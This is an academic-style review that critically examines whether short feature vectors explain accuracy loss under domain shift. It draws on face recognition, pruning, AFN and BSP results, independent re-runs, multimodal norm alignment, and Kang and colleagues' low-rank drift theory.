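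Kim, Jain and Liu (2022), in *AdaFace*, measured the correlation between feature norm and image quality. They took 1,534 random images from a face network's training data, which included artificially cropped and blurred copies, and scored their quality with BRISQUE, an algorithm that doesn't need an undamaged original for comparison. By the end of training, the correlation was 0.52, so quality accounted for about 27% of the variation in norm. The correlation between quality and the probability that the network gave to the right person was lower.

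These face networks help separate whether short feature vectors cause errors or only predict them, because vector length does not affect the networks' decisions. During training, they rescale every feature vector to the same length before computing the logits, and afterwards they compare two photographs using only the cosine of the angle between their vectors. A short vector therefore cannot directly cause an error in such a comparison. If short vectors still go with bad photographs, they are a symptom of whatever makes those photographs hard to recognise.

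Length and direction also change together in these networks. *A Quality Aware Sample-to-Sample Comparison for Face Recognition* (2023) reports that faces with high norms point very close to the centre of their class, while faces with low norms are less similar to it. A blurred face may therefore have both a short vector and a poor direction, but only the direction affects the comparison. The relationship is loose, however. *MagFace* (2021) finds that good photographs close to their class centre vary widely in norm in a network trained with ArcFace, a widely used loss for face recognition. It proposes a loss that ties the norm more closely to quality, so how well the norm indicates quality depends partly on how the network was trained.

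A norm that tracks image quality may still be a poor guide to errors. *FunFace* (Babnik, Boutros and colleagues, 2026) compared AdaFace's feature norms with estimates of biometric utility, or how useful a photograph is for recognising the person in it. All three methods used to estimate utility gave the same pattern. The norm rose with utility among the least useful photographs but fell as utility rose among the more useful ones, and photographs with high norms ranged widely in utility. A very low norm was therefore a fairly good sign that a photograph was useless, but a high norm was not a reliable sign that it was useful.

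Babnik and colleagues also tested whether BRISQUE, the quality score that Kim and colleagues had used, can identify the photographs that cause errors. They discarded the photographs with the lowest scores and measured how often the network failed to match two photographs of the same person. These failures became more frequent when they discarded by BRISQUE score, but less frequent when they used one of the utility estimates. So the correlation of 0.52 between norms and BRISQUE scores does not show that low norms predict errors. The utility scores are also estimates, and comparing them with norms does not count actual mistakes.

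*Ring loss* (2018) describes a way in which unequal norms could do harm during training. Suppose the first class's weight vector should give a higher score to an example of its own class, at angle θ₁ to it, than to an example of another class, at angle θ₂. If the other example's feature vector is r times as long, this requires

cos θ₁ > r × cos θ₂

With θ₂ at 60°, the first example can be up to 60° from its weight vector when r is 1, but only 41° when r is 1.5, and no angle is small enough when r is 2. Unequal norms therefore leave classes with short features a smaller range of allowed angles. But this inequality compares two images' scores for one class, while a deployed classifier compares one image's scores for several classes, and the image's feature norm multiplies all of those scores equally.

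The face results may not apply to VisDA2017 for two further reasons. First, face networks often have to compare novel-class inputs, people who were not in the training data, whereas every VisDA2017 photograph belongs to a trained class. Second, a blurred face has lost information that a sharp one contains, but a photograph of a car is not a damaged version of a computer rendering and may contain more detail, in a form that the network has not learned to use.

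### Small weights and short features

Xu and colleagues took the idea that features with small norms carry little information from work on network pruning. Pruning makes networks faster by removing parts that contribute little, which researchers often choose by size. *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (2016) tested this on VGG-16, a convolutional network, with CIFAR-10 images. In most layers, removing the filters with the smallest weights preserved more accuracy than removing filters at random. Removing those with the largest weights reduced accuracy quickly. Xu and colleagues reasoned that if small parts of a network matter little, making target features larger should make them more useful.

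It is doubtful that conclusions about filters apply to images. Pruning compares filters that each process every image, while the smaller-feature-norm hypothesis compares images that pass through the same filters. A filter can be dispensable because it responds weakly to everything, but we can infer little from this about an image to which many useful filters respond weakly.

The assumption is not safe for filters either. In *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2018) point out that the size of a coefficient in a linear regression indicates its importance only if the inputs have a common scale. For example, a model that predicts weight from height might have a coefficient of 80 kilograms per metre. If height is measured in millimetres instead, the coefficient becomes 0.08 kilograms per millimetre, but height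 is just as informative.

Neural networks allow similar changes of scale. If a batch normalisation layer follows a filter, doubling all the filter's weights has no effect on the output, because the layer divides by a standard deviation that has also doubled. In a network of linear layers, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged. Ye and colleagues conclude that comparing norms across layers can be misleading. Their pruning method instead uses the scale factors γ of the batch normalisation layers, since each γ multiplies an activation that already has a standard scale.

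Their argument about weights and channels also has a consequence for feature vectors. Suppose a source image has the feature vector (4, 1) and a target image has (1, 3), with lengths of 4.1 and 3.2. If we triple the second entry for every image and divide the head's weights for that entry by 3, the vectors become (4, 3) and (1, 9), with lengths of 5 and 9.1. The logits do not change, so the network makes the same predictions with the same confidence, but the target image now has the longer vector. In the networks that Xu and colleagues use, the last layer before the head applies batch normalisation and then a ReLU, so tripling the scale and offset for one entry would triple that entry. Rescaling the features can therefore change which image has the shorter vector without affecting accuracy.

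Norms could still be a useful warning sign in practice, because training doesn't choose the scales arbitrarily. Ye and colleagues note that gradient descent is very inefficient at exploring such rescalings, so norms could follow a consistent pattern across trained networks. But the pattern would have to come from training, because a short vector is not inherently less informative than a long one.

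Other pruning research also distinguishes a filter's size from its usefulness. *Filter Pruning via Geometric Median for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Acceleration* (2018) removes filters that resemble others in their layer, even large ones, because the remaining filters can replace them. According to the survey *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020), this method cut the computation in a ResNet-50 by 53.5%, compared with 36.7% to 44% for three other methods, with a similar loss of accuracy. The survey also reports that pruning by norm works when the norms vary widely and some are very small. Without such a spread, no threshold separates the filters that contribute from those that do not.

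Fitting a new head to the short target features using target labels, much as Kirichenko and colleagues did for Waterbirds, would test more directly whether those features lack information. If every target vector had the same direction as a source vector but a tenth of its length, a head with weights ten times as large would give the same probabilities as the original head gives on the source. If the new head still performed badly on new target images, the features would lack information that a linear head can use, which would be a stronger finding than a low norm.

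## Experiments that enlarge feature norms

Xu and colleagues tested their explanation by training networks to produce longer feature vectors and measuring whether target accuracy rose. Their method, Adaptive Feature Norm (AFN), adds a penalty on feature length to the ordinary training loss. Computing a length requires no label, so AFN can use unlabelled target images in training. Hard AFN (HAFN) pulls the average length in both domains towards one fixed value, and Stepwise AFN (SAFN) pushes every vector to grow a little at each training step.

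### One length for both domains

HAFN minimises

loss = source classification loss + λ × [d(mean source norm, R) + d(mean target norm, R)]

The first term is the usual cross-entropy on labelled source images. The two terms in brackets measure how far each domain's average feature norm is from R, a length the developer chooses. λ sets the weight of these penalties relative to the cross-entropy. Xu and colleagues call d the L2 distance, which for two numbers is usually written in a loss as the squared difference. On most benchmarks they set λ to 0.05 and R to 25.

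If the target norms average 10 and R = 25, the target penalty is 0.05 × 15², or 11.25. Guessing evenly among Office-Home's 65 classes gives a classification loss of 4.2, so at first the penalty dominates training. Its slope, which determines how strongly gradient descent changes the weights, is 2 × 0.05 × 15 = 1.5. With R = 1,000 the slope would be 99, and updates of that size can undo what the network has already learned.

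That is why R cannot rise without limit. Xu and colleagues report that the gradients from the penalty may explode when R is extremely large. They tried values from 5 to 35 on VisDA2017 and on one transfer in Office-31, a benchmark of office objects. Accuracy first rose with R and then fell, which they attribute to the same instability. If they are right, the fall shows that HAFN is a poor way to lengthen features, but not that features can be too long.

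### A small step at every iteration

SAFN replaces the two penalties on averages with a penalty on each image:

loss = source classification loss + λ × average of d(previous norm + Δr, current norm)

The average runs over source and target images together. The previous norm is the length of the image's feature vector under the weights from the last iteration, and training treats it as a fixed number. The step Δr is 1 on most benchmarks, so every vector starts each update Δr short of its goal. With λ at 0.05, the slope is 2 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.1 for a vector of length 10 and for one of length 1,000, so the push toward longer vectors stays the same as they grow. On VisDA2017, where the synthetic source images are easy to fit, Xu and colleagues lowered λ to 0.01 and Δr to 0.3.

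They also describe a variant with a final length R, meant to stop endless growth. Its goal is the larger of R and the previous norm plus Δr. As printed, this formula sets a minimum but no maximum. With R = 25 and Δr = 1, a vector of length 10 gets a goal of 25, but a vector of length 30 gets a goal of 31. Taking the smaller of the two would stop the growth. They report that the variant's results differed only slightly from those of plain SAFN.

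SAFN's success fits both the hypothesis that small norms are the problem and the hypothesis that misaligned norms are. Xu and colleagues take it as evidence for the first, because SAFN doesn't force the two domains to have the same average norm. But adding the same amount to every norm also makes the norms more alike in relative terms. If the source averages 20 and the target 10, adding 30 to both gives 50 and 40, and the ratio falls from 2 to 1.25. The ratio may matter more than the difference, because the head can undo any common change of scale by adjusting its weights. SAFN therefore lengthens the target features and also partly aligns their norms with the source's.

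### Accuracy after enlargement

The table gives the average target accuracy, in per cent, that Xu and colleagues report. ImageCLEF-DA has 12 classes that three photo collections share. CDAN resembles DANN, but its discriminator also receives the network's class predictions.

| Benchmark | Source-only | DANN | CDAN | HAFN | SAFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 46.1 | 57.6 | 63.8 | 65.4 | 67.3 |
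| Office-31 | 76.1 | 82.2 | 86.6 | 83.9 | 85.7 |
| ImageCLEF-DA | 80.7 | 85.0 | 87.1 | 86.3 | 88.1 |

The comparison with CDAN is slightly unfair to AFN. The CDAN figures come from the best model, tested on ten crops of each image, while the AFN figures are averages over three runs with a single central crop. With ten crops, SAFN reaches 68.5% on Office-Home. On Office-31, Xu and colleagues give a ten-crop figure, 87.6%, only for SAFN combined with entropy minimisation, which trains the network to make confident predictions on target images.

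On VisDA2017, SAFN raised average accuracy from 52.4% to 76.1%. The best competing method, which trains two classifiers against the feature extractor, reached 71.9%. Accuracy on knives rose from 17.9% to 79.0% and on people from 31.2% to 79.6%. Accuracy on plants, which DANN had lowered by 29 points, rose by 9. Average accuracy also rose steadily as the researchers increased the share of unlabelled target photographs from 25% to 100%.

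Accuracy on trucks rose only from 8.5% to 24.4%. SAFN applies the same penalty to photographs of trucks and knives, so the truck feature vectors may have grown too. If they did, longer vectors still left three quarters of the trucks misclassified. Xu and colleagues don't report norms by class, however, so the truck vectors may have stayed short.

### When the target lacks some of the classes

The larger gains claimed in the paper's abstract, 11.5 points on Office-Home and 17.1 on VisDA2017, are from the partial setting, in which the target has 25 of the 65 source classes on Office-Home and 6 of the 12 on VisDA2017. They are SAFN's lead over PADA, an adversarial method that gives less weight to source classes that seem absent from the target. SAFN scored 73.6% against PADA's 62.1% on Office-Home and 70.7% against 53.5% on VisDA2017. In the standard setting, SAFN led the best competitor by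 4.7 points on Office-Home and 4.2 on VisDA2017.

The partial setting is unusually hard for alignment methods, because perfectly aligned features make a classifier predict each class as often in the target as in the source. With such features, if the target has only six of 12 equally common source classes, a classifier that is perfect on the source cannot exceed 50% on the target. On the partial version of Office-Home, DANN scored 47.4%, compared with 53.7% without adaptation. A penalty on feature length does not force the target features to cover the absent classes, so some of SAFN's lead over adversarial methods reflects the harm that alignment does in this setting. That harm cannot explain why SAFN also beat the source-only model, by 18 points on Office-Home and 22 on VisDA2017 with a single crop.

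Xu and colleagues also compared SAFN with labelling a few target images. On the partial version of VisDA2017, training with labels for 1% of the target images, at most about 550 photographs, beat SAFN by 20.6 points. SAFN's accuracy was 70.7%, which implies about 91% for training with the labels. The gap shrank to 5.0 points when they removed the six source classes absent from the target, so irrelevant source classes reduce SAFN's accuracy too, though less than they reduce that of the adversarial methods. On three Office-Home transfers, SAFN beat labelling 5% of the target images by 5.4 to 9.6 points.

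When the gap is as wide as the one between renderings and photographs, a developer would gain more from a few hundred labels than from longer features. Most of the errors that remained after enlargement were avoidable, since a network of the same kind could classify these photographs well. It is unclear whether the features learned from renderings already held the necessary information, because the labelled photographs could have changed the features as well.

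### What else could have raised accuracy

Raising Office-Home accuracy by 21 points requires changing the directions of the feature vectors, unless the head's biases cause a large share of a source-only model's errors. A network could satisfy the AFN penalty by doubling every scale γ and offset β in the batch normalisation layer before the head, but this would double every feature vector without changing its direction. Predicted labels would then change only where the biases had determined which class scored highest.

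The penalty could change the direction of feature vectors indirectly. In a simplified last feature layer without batch normalisation, a weight update that lengthens one image's feature vector pushes that vector along its own direction. Because all images share the weights, the update also pushes other images' vectors along the first image's direction, and more strongly the more similar their incoming activations are. Suppose the two entries of a feature vector respond to horses and dogs, and the vectors of most target horses point along (1, 0). An unusual horse has the vector (3, 4), which the network labels "dog". If the updates for similar images move it by 2 along (1, 0), it becomes (5, 4), and the label changes to "horse". If most of the similar images' vectors had pointed towards "dog", the same process would have spread the error. On this account, enlargement works by grouping similar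 target images, much as training on a network's own predictions does, and the extra length is a by-product.

Longer features also sharpen the softmax, which changes what the network learns from the source. With two classes, an image's effect on the logits is proportional to the probability of the wrong class. If the correct class's logit leads by 1, that probability is 0.27. If it trails by 1, the probability is 0.73, so the misclassified image counts 2.7 times as much. If all features become five times longer, the probabilities become 0.007 and 0.993, and the misclassified image counts about 150 times as much. Multiplying the logits by 5 would produce the same concentration on hard source images, with no penalty on target features. Comparing SAFN with a network trained that way would show how much of the gain comes from sharpening alone.

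Xu and colleagues write that HAFN was effective even at R = 1, although they give no figure. They treat this as a small norm, and a rough calculation suggests it is very small. If a batch normalisation layer has γ = 1 and β = 0 and its outputs are normally distributed, each entry has an average square of ½ after the ReLU. A vector of 1,000 entries, one of the sizes they tested, then has a length of about √500, or 22. Setting R to 1 would shorten such vectors by more than 95%, while the default of 25 would hardly lengthen them. If target accuracy improves when the target features shrink that much, their shortness cannot have been the main problem.

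Larger values of R did work better, but this could simply be because they make training on the source easier. If the 65 class vectors of Office-Home have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, a feature vector of length 1 that points exactly at the right class gives that class a probability of only 4%, while one of length 25 gives it nearly 100%. With R = 1, the head's weights therefore have to grow much longer before the network can fit even the source images.

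The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. AFN networks have their own task-specific layers and a modified form of dropout, a technique that randomly sets some activations to 0 during training. Ordinary dropout rescales the remaining activations to preserve their average, which increases the average squared length of the vector. Xu and colleagues rescale them to preserve the squared length instead. *Transferability vs. Discriminability* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a paper on a competing method, lists the same source-only accuracies as Xu and colleagues on all six Office-31 transfers, to the first decimal, and the same accuracies for DANN, CDAN and three other methods. At least one team, and probably both, must have copied them from earlier papers. If the Office-Home baseline also came from elsewhere, the gain from 46.1% to 67.3% includes the effects of every difference between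 the two training set-ups.

### Re-runs under equal tuning

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim removed many of these differences in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation: A Reality Check* (2021). They started every method from the same source-only ResNet-50 and used the same optimiser and batch size. For each method and transfer, they tried 100 random settings, picked the best and trained four more networks with it. They used the stepwise form of AFN. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

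| Method | Office-31 | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 81.3 | 62.6 |
| AFN | 85.0 | 63.7 |
| Entropy minimisation | 85.8 | 66.7 |
| DANN | 86.7 | 65.7 |
| AFN and DANN together | 86.8 | 65.7 |

Musgrave and his co-authors held back a fifth of the images from training, but their source-only model still scored 16.5 points higher on Office-Home than the one in Xu and colleagues' table. AFN improved on it by 1.1 points, compared with 21 points in the original paper. On Office-31, the gain was 3.7 points instead of 9.6. AFN raised accuracy on nine of the twelve Office-Home transfers and lowered it on three. It also lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on the Office-31 transfer from webcam pictures to Amazon product pictures. Adding AFN to DANN made almost no difference on either benchmark.

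On the transfer from plain handwritten digits to digits on coloured backgrounds, lengthening features with AFN raised accuracy from 57.7% to 60.9%, a gain of about 3 points. DANN reached 93.8% with the same images, a gain of about 36 points. If short features were the main cause of lost accuracy in general, AFN should have recovered many more of those 36 points.

Entropy minimisation sharpens predictions on the target directly, without any penalty on feature length. It beat AFN on both office benchmarks, as one would expect if AFN worked partly through sharpening. However, entropy minimisation may itself lengthen features, and it did slightly worse than the source-only model on the digits.

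The re-run also has limits. The search covered the values of λ and Δr that Xu and colleagues had used, but the network's final layers had no batch normalisation, and the whole network used a single learning rate. Musgrave and colleagues acknowledge that some methods may need other settings to perform at their best. They also measured accuracy on held-out target images and weighted each class equally, so their results are not directly comparable with the original ones, and comparisons within their table are more reliable than comparisons between the two papers.

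Other methods' advantages shrank too. In papers published in 2021, the best method's reported lead over the source-only model averaged 32.5 points on the Office-Home transfer with the widest gap. In the re-run, the widest gap was 12.7 points. This is partly because researchers rarely re-implement old baselines or tune them as carefully as their own methods.

All the accuracies in the re-run are also optimistic, because the researchers used target labels to choose the settings. A developer without target labels must rely on a substitute score. The best of the four substitutes they tried for AFN is highest when predictions are confident for each image but varied across images. Choosing by this score instead of target labels lowered AFN's accuracy by 3.4 points on average, even after they had discarded networks with poor source accuracy. That is about as much as AFN gained on Office-31 and three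 times what it gained on Office-Home. Published studies mostly avoid this problem by using the labels. Among 35 papers with official code, the code for 30 chose models by their accuracy on all the target data.

*Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022), a larger follow-up, compared eight such substitute scores on a million saved models. Two of its three new scores did best in various settings, but in many cases no score beat a simple baseline. Musgrave and colleagues also stress that the choice of hyperparameters can change accuracy dramatically, which is a reason to distrust small differences between adaptation methods tuned by different teams.

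### Shrinking the largest components

Chen and colleagues report that their method, Batch Spectral Penalization (BSP), which penalizes large features, improves transfer. If longer features transfer better, such a penalty should make transfer worse.

BSP stacks the feature vectors of a batch into a matrix and computes the matrix's singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. Each belongs to a direction in feature space. The first direction is the one along which the vectors extend furthest in total, and σ₁² is the sum of their squared components along it. The second is the same for what remains at right angles to the first, and so on. The squares of all the singular values therefore add up to the sum of the squared feature norms in the batch. Chen and colleagues add this penalty to the loss of an adversarial method such as DANN:

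BSP penalty = sum of (σ²ₛ,ᵢ + σ²ₜ,ᵢ) for i = 1 to k

Here s and t stand for the source and target batches, and k is the number of large singular values to penalise. If the other singular values stay the same, the penalty makes the feature vectors shorter.

The vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) illustrate why that might help. Both have length 3.2, and the angle between them is 37°. The matrix with these vectors as rows has squared singular values of 18, from the shared first entry, and 2, from the second entry, in which they differ. Shrinking the first entry from 3 to 1 gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have length 1.4 and are at right angles. Tripling the original vectors instead would increase their length to 9.5 and leave the angle at 37°. A suitable head could separate the two vectors in every case, but after the shrinkage the entry that distinguishes them is as large as the one they share.

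Chen and colleagues arrived at the penalty by examining DANN's features. They found that a new classifier, trained with labels on those features, made more errors than one trained on an ordinary ResNet-50's features. Adversarial training had made both the domains and the classes harder to tell apart. They then compared source and target directions of equal rank, and only those with the largest singular values tended to correspond across domains. The survey *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that the other directions may reflect differences between the domains, so adversarial training suppresses them too strongly, even though they help to distinguish classes. Penalising the largest singular values strengthens the other directions by comparison.

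Chen and colleagues report that BSP raises Office-31 accuracy from 82.2% to 87.7% for DANN and from 86.6% to 88.5% for CDAN. Both results with BSP are better than SAFN's 85.7%. *Catastrophic Forgetting Meets Negative Transfer*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), also uses a spectral penalty, but it shrinks the smallest singular values and applies to fine-tuning a pretrained network on a new task. *Bridging Adversarial and Statistical Domain Transfer via Spectral Adaptation Networks* (2020) returns to domain adaptation and, like BSP, reduces the influence of the large singular values. Which singular values to shrink therefore seems to depend on the problem.

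BSP's advantage also disappeared under equal tuning. In the re-run by Musgrave and colleagues, DANN with BSP scored 86.1% on Office-31 and 65.3% on Office-Home, slightly below DANN alone on both. BSP without DANN gained 1.2 points over the source-only model on Office-31 and lost 0.5 on Office-Home. These results therefore do not show that shrinking features is better than enlarging them. BSP also does not constrain the total feature length, since the smaller components can grow while the largest shrink. But it does challenge the inference from "enlargement helped" to "large features are more transferable", because the same kind of evidence, published in the same year on the same benchmark, supports a penalty on the largest components.

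### Balancing the lengths of sound and vision

Feature length has a more direct effect in networks that combine several kinds of input. In *Cross-Domain First Person Audio-Visual Action Recognition through Relative Norm Alignment*, Planamente, Plizzari and colleagues (2021) trained networks to recognise eight actions, such as washing and cutting, in videos from cameras that people wore in their kitchens. Each network has one extractor and head for the images and another pair for the sound, and adds their logits.

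Suppose the sound features have length 10 and favour "wash" by a cosine difference of 0.3, while the visual features have length 2 and favour "cut" by 0.8. With weight vectors of length 1 and no biases, sound contributes a lead of 3 for "wash" and vision a lead of 1.6 for "cut", so the network predicts "wash". If both feature vectors had length 6, the leads would be 1.8 and 4.8, and it would predict "cut". In this design, changing the lengths alone can change the label even without biases, but only if their ratio changes. Changing the ratio changes the direction of the vector formed by joining the two, whereas scaling both equally does not.

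Planamente and colleagues found that the sound features were longer than the visual ones after ordinary training. Their Relative Norm Alignment loss pushes this ratio towards 1:

mean visual norm / mean sound norm → 1

The network can meet this condition by lengthening the visual features, by shortening the sound features, or both. When the network was trained on one kitchen and tested on another, without any target data, the loss raised average accuracy from 41.9% to 45.8%. With two training kitchens, it raised average accuracy from 44.7% to 51.1%. When unlabelled target videos were available, accuracy with the loss reached 47.7%, about the same as with a more complex method that combines adversarial training with a second training task.

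They also tried a version closer to HAFN, which pulls both norms towards a fixed value halfway between their original averages. It did worse than the ratio in every setting, most clearly with two training kitchens, where it reached 46.7% instead of 51.1%. Their explanation is nearly the reverse of Xu and colleagues'. They argue that holding norms down limits how much the network can encode, so it keeps the information that distinguishes actions and drops details specific to one kitchen. The accuracy results do not separate this effect from that of balancing sound and vision.

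In *Relative Norm Alignment for Tackling Domain Shift in Deep Multi-modal Classification*, Planamente, Plizzari and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to other combinations of inputs and to tasks such as object recognition and fatigue detection. When adapting to unlabelled target data, they combined the approach with an adversarial loss and a term that regularises the target predictions, so those results do not isolate the effect of the norms.

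Balancing feature norms also helps when there is no distribution shift. In the kitchen experiments, the loss raised accuracy by 3.3 points, from 59.8% to 63.1%, when training and test videos came from the same domain. In the same set of comparisons, it gained 4.8 points when the training and test videos came from different kitchens. A good part of that gain probably comes from using sound and vision together more effectively, which would help in any kitchen.

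## Why unfamiliar inputs produce smaller features

Xu and colleagues' experiments changed the length of feature vectors, but they did not show why shifted inputs had short ones. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) argue that the cause is in the network's weights, because training tunes each layer to the directions of the source features. An unfamiliar input's features point partly in other directions, so they get shorter from layer to layer. If this is right, the short final vector results from a change in direction in earlier layers.

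### From low-rank weights to short features

A layer multiplies the incoming vector φ by a weight matrix W, adds biases and usually applies a ReLU. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions, and it multiplies the part of φ along each one by a corresponding singular value. The rank of the matrix is the number of nonzero singular values. A low-rank matrix passes on only the parts of φ along a few directions and removes the rest, while a matrix close to low rank passes on the rest weakly.

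Kang and colleagues' explanation has five steps:

1. Training leaves the weight matrices close to low rank.
2. The features of training images lie mostly in the directions that the matrices pass on strongly, so they keep their length.
3. The features of an unfamiliar image lie partly outside those directions.
4. Each layer weakens the part that lies outside, so the vector becomes shorter as it moves through the network.
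5. Little of the image's signal reaches the last layers, and the biases, which are the same for every image, determine most of the output.

The first step can happen even though the training objective doesn't explicitly require low-rank weights. In some kinds of network, gradient descent tends towards the smallest weights that fit the training data. Strength in a direction that the source features never use makes the weights larger without improving the fit.

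Depth adds a second reason. Suppose a network has to amplify a signal 100 times. It can use one chain of weights, with one weight per layer, or two such chains that each amplify it 50 times and add their results. With two layers, the squared weights sum to 200 either way. With ten layers, they sum to about 25 for one chain and 44 for two, so keeping this sum small now favours a single chain.

### A rank-one layer in numbers

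The simplest case is a layer of rank one, which passes on a single direction v and sends the result out along a direction u:

Wφ = (v · φ) u

In this example, v = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and u = (0, 0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. The layer receives a source picture of a fox as φ = (8, 6, 0), which has length 10 and points in the same direction as v. The inner product of φ and v is 10, so the layer outputs 10u = (0, 6, 8), which also has length 10.

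A shifted picture of a fox gives the input vector (4, 3, 8.7), which also has length 10. Its inner product with v is only 5, so the output is (0, 3, 4), with length 5. Only a quarter of the input's squared length lies along v. The layer discards the large third entry, and no later layer can recover it, even by doubling the output to restore its length.

If every later layer passed on exactly the direction it received, the shifted vector would stay at half the length of the source vector. But each real layer passes on several directions, so a vector can lose length more than once. If two more layers each halve the shifted vector and leave the source vector unchanged, the shifted vector ends with a length of 1.25 and the source vector with a length of 10.

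In this example, the head belongs to the classifier from the forest where 80% of the animals are deer. Each unit of feature length adds 0.6 to fox's lead over deer, and the biases subtract log 4, or 1.39, from the total because deer are four times as common. The last column shows the same head without this difference in bias, as it might be after training on equal numbers of deer and foxes.

| Feature norm | Lead for fox before biases | Probability of fox, 80% deer in training | Probability of fox, equal classes |
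|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.00 | 99% | 99.8% |
| 1.25 | 0.75 | 35% | 68% |
| 0 | 0 | 20% | 50% |

The classifier trained mostly on deer mislabels the short vector. As the vector's length approaches 0, this classifier's output approaches the class frequencies of its training data. The classifier trained on equal numbers of each class becomes less confident but still answers "fox" for any length above 0.

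On CIFAR-10, where every class has the same number of images, shorter feature vectors alone would therefore explain few misclassifications. The layers must also have removed the evidence for the right class, or the remaining evidence must favour a wrong one.

### Measurements on rotated digits and noisy photographs

Kang and colleagues checked the steps on two networks, a small four-layer one for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10. They rotated the digits and added noise to the photographs by increasing amounts. The classes stayed the same, so these are covariate shifts. At several layers they computed

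norm ratio = average of |Wφ|² on shifted images / average of |Wφ|² on training images

In the later layers, this ratio fell consistently as rotation or noise increased, and the drop was larger in deeper layers.

A small |Wφ| could mean that φ was already short or that it pointed in the wrong direction. To separate the two, Kang and colleagues took one layer of each network and measured how much of φ lay along the matrix's top singular directions:

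share passed on = |part of φ along the top directions|² / |φ|²

In the fox example, this share is 100% for the source picture and 25% for the shifted one. In both networks, the share fell as the shift grew. This supports the third step, because the share would have stayed the same if the vector had only become shorter.

The last step was to calculate what the network would output if one of its final layers received no signal, so that only the biases from that layer onward had any effect. For a classifier, the result closely matched the class frequencies in the training data. For a network trained with squared error to predict rewards, it matched the best constant prediction.

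The same trends appeared in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-Sketch and the renditions in ImageNet-R. Kang and colleagues also found similar trends on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in networks with batch normalisation, with layer normalisation (which computes its statistics within each image) and with neither. Outdated batch statistics can shorten features, as in the fog example, but they cannot fully explain the shrinkage if it also occurs in networks that do not store them.

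These measurements come from trained networks, without any change to the rank of their weights. They show that unfamiliar images overlap less with the weights and have shorter vectors after the weights are applied. A direct test would change the rank of the weights and check whether the amount of shrinkage also changes.

### Drift towards the optimal constant solution

The output that minimises the average training loss when the network has to ignore its input is the optimal constant solution:

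f* = the constant f that minimises the average of loss(f, yᵢ) over the training labels yᵢ

With the usual cross-entropy loss, the best constant prediction gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. With squared error, it is the average training label. For a network that predicts a normal distribution instead of a single number, it is a normal distribution with the mean and variance of all the training labels, which is much wider than the one the network would usually predict for a single input.

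Kang and colleagues tested whether outputs approach this constant on eight data sets. The shifts included corrupted CIFAR-10 images, sketches and renditions of ImageNet classes, Office-Home pictures in other styles, skin images from another country, blurred faces, and Amazon reviews by new users. Two further tests kept the same classes but changed the kinds of object within them. They used convolutional networks for images and a small version of BERT for text, and each point in the results summarises five training runs.

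They measured the size of each shift by training a simple classifier to distinguish the training inputs from the test inputs. The score was the classifier's average confidence that a test input came from the test set, which is 0.5 if the two sets look the same and 1 if the classifier can separate them perfectly. As the score rose, the networks' outputs generally moved closer to the optimal constant solution for all three kinds of loss. Exceptions included images altered by an adversary.

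For classification, the result is less distinctive than it sounds. Kang and colleagues measure the distance between the predicted probabilities and the class frequencies by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With K equally common classes, this equals

distance = log K − entropy of the predicted probabilities

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. On balanced data, the optimal constant solution gives every class the same probability, so a network's output gets closer to it as entropy rises. With ten classes, the distance from this solution is 2.3 for a network that puts all its probability on one class and 0 for one that divides it equally. On such data, a drift towards the optimal constant solution is therefore the same as a loss of confidence, which researchers had already observed in classifiers.

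The networks that predict a normal distribution are therefore a better test. If a shift simply made all outputs smaller, the predicted variance would fall. On rotated digits and noisy photographs, it instead rose towards the variance of the training labels. This fits the idea that the biases encode a sensible default output, which the network moves towards as the signal from the input weakens. A developer can use this default by choosing a loss for which the best constant output is to abstain.

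The text result is weaker evidence than the image results because Kang and colleagues kept only the misclassified reviews from new users to make the shift larger. Classifiers are often less confident when they are wrong, so this selection could by itself have moved the average output closer to the constant.

All the distances are also averages over whole data sets, so they do not show whether the images with the shortest features are the ones the network misclassifies.

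### What the theorem proves

Kang and colleagues also prove Theorem 4.1, which is about a simplified network with ReLU layers, no biases, and a single output that should be positive for one class and negative for the other. Training uses the exponential loss, exp(−y × output) for a label y of 1 or −1, and gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They assume that the trained network is deeper and wider than some other network that can give every training example an output with the right sign and an absolute value of at least 1.

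Under these conditions, the theorem says that the weights converge, apart from their overall scale, to a solution with one special direction in each layer. If the shifted inputs have only a small average component along that direction in any one layer, the size of the network's output on them is also small on average:

average |output| ≤ about C × (ε + remainder)

Here ε is the average component along the special direction, and C is a constant that limits how strongly the layers can amplify a signal. A companion result shows that if the network fits a large enough training set, the average length of its source features in each layer cannot fall below a certain level.

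The remainder is needed because the matrices are only approximately rank one. The theorem gives it as another constant raised to the power −1/L, times √((L + 1)/L), where L is the number of layers. Both factors approach 1 as L grows, so the bound does not approach 0 even when ε is 0. An earlier line of the proof has a tighter term that does shrink as L grows. If its constant is 1, this term equals 1/√L, which is about 0.32 for ten layers and 0.1 for a hundred. The intended conclusion therefore seems plausible for very deep networks, although the printed bound is too loose to prove it.

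The proof also assumes that training reaches the solution with the smallest weights, but the results it builds on guarantee only a stationary point, where no small change in the weights gives an immediate improvement. The theorem limits only the network's output, which can be small even when the last feature vector is long, if that vector points away from the head's weights.

The largest gap in the argument is that the theorem assumes unfamiliar features do not align with the special direction, without proving that this happens under real shifts. Kang and colleagues hypothesize that it does, because training never adjusts the network to such inputs. Their measurements on digits and photographs support this hypothesis, but the theorem does not cover the networks they measured, which had ten classes and biases.

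A separate result covers a bias added to the final output. Training makes this bias proportional to the sum of the labels, 1 or −1, of the training examples that the network classifies by the narrowest margin. If those examples have about the same class frequencies as the whole training set, the bias approximates the optimal constant solution. It may not do so if most of those examples belong to a rare class.

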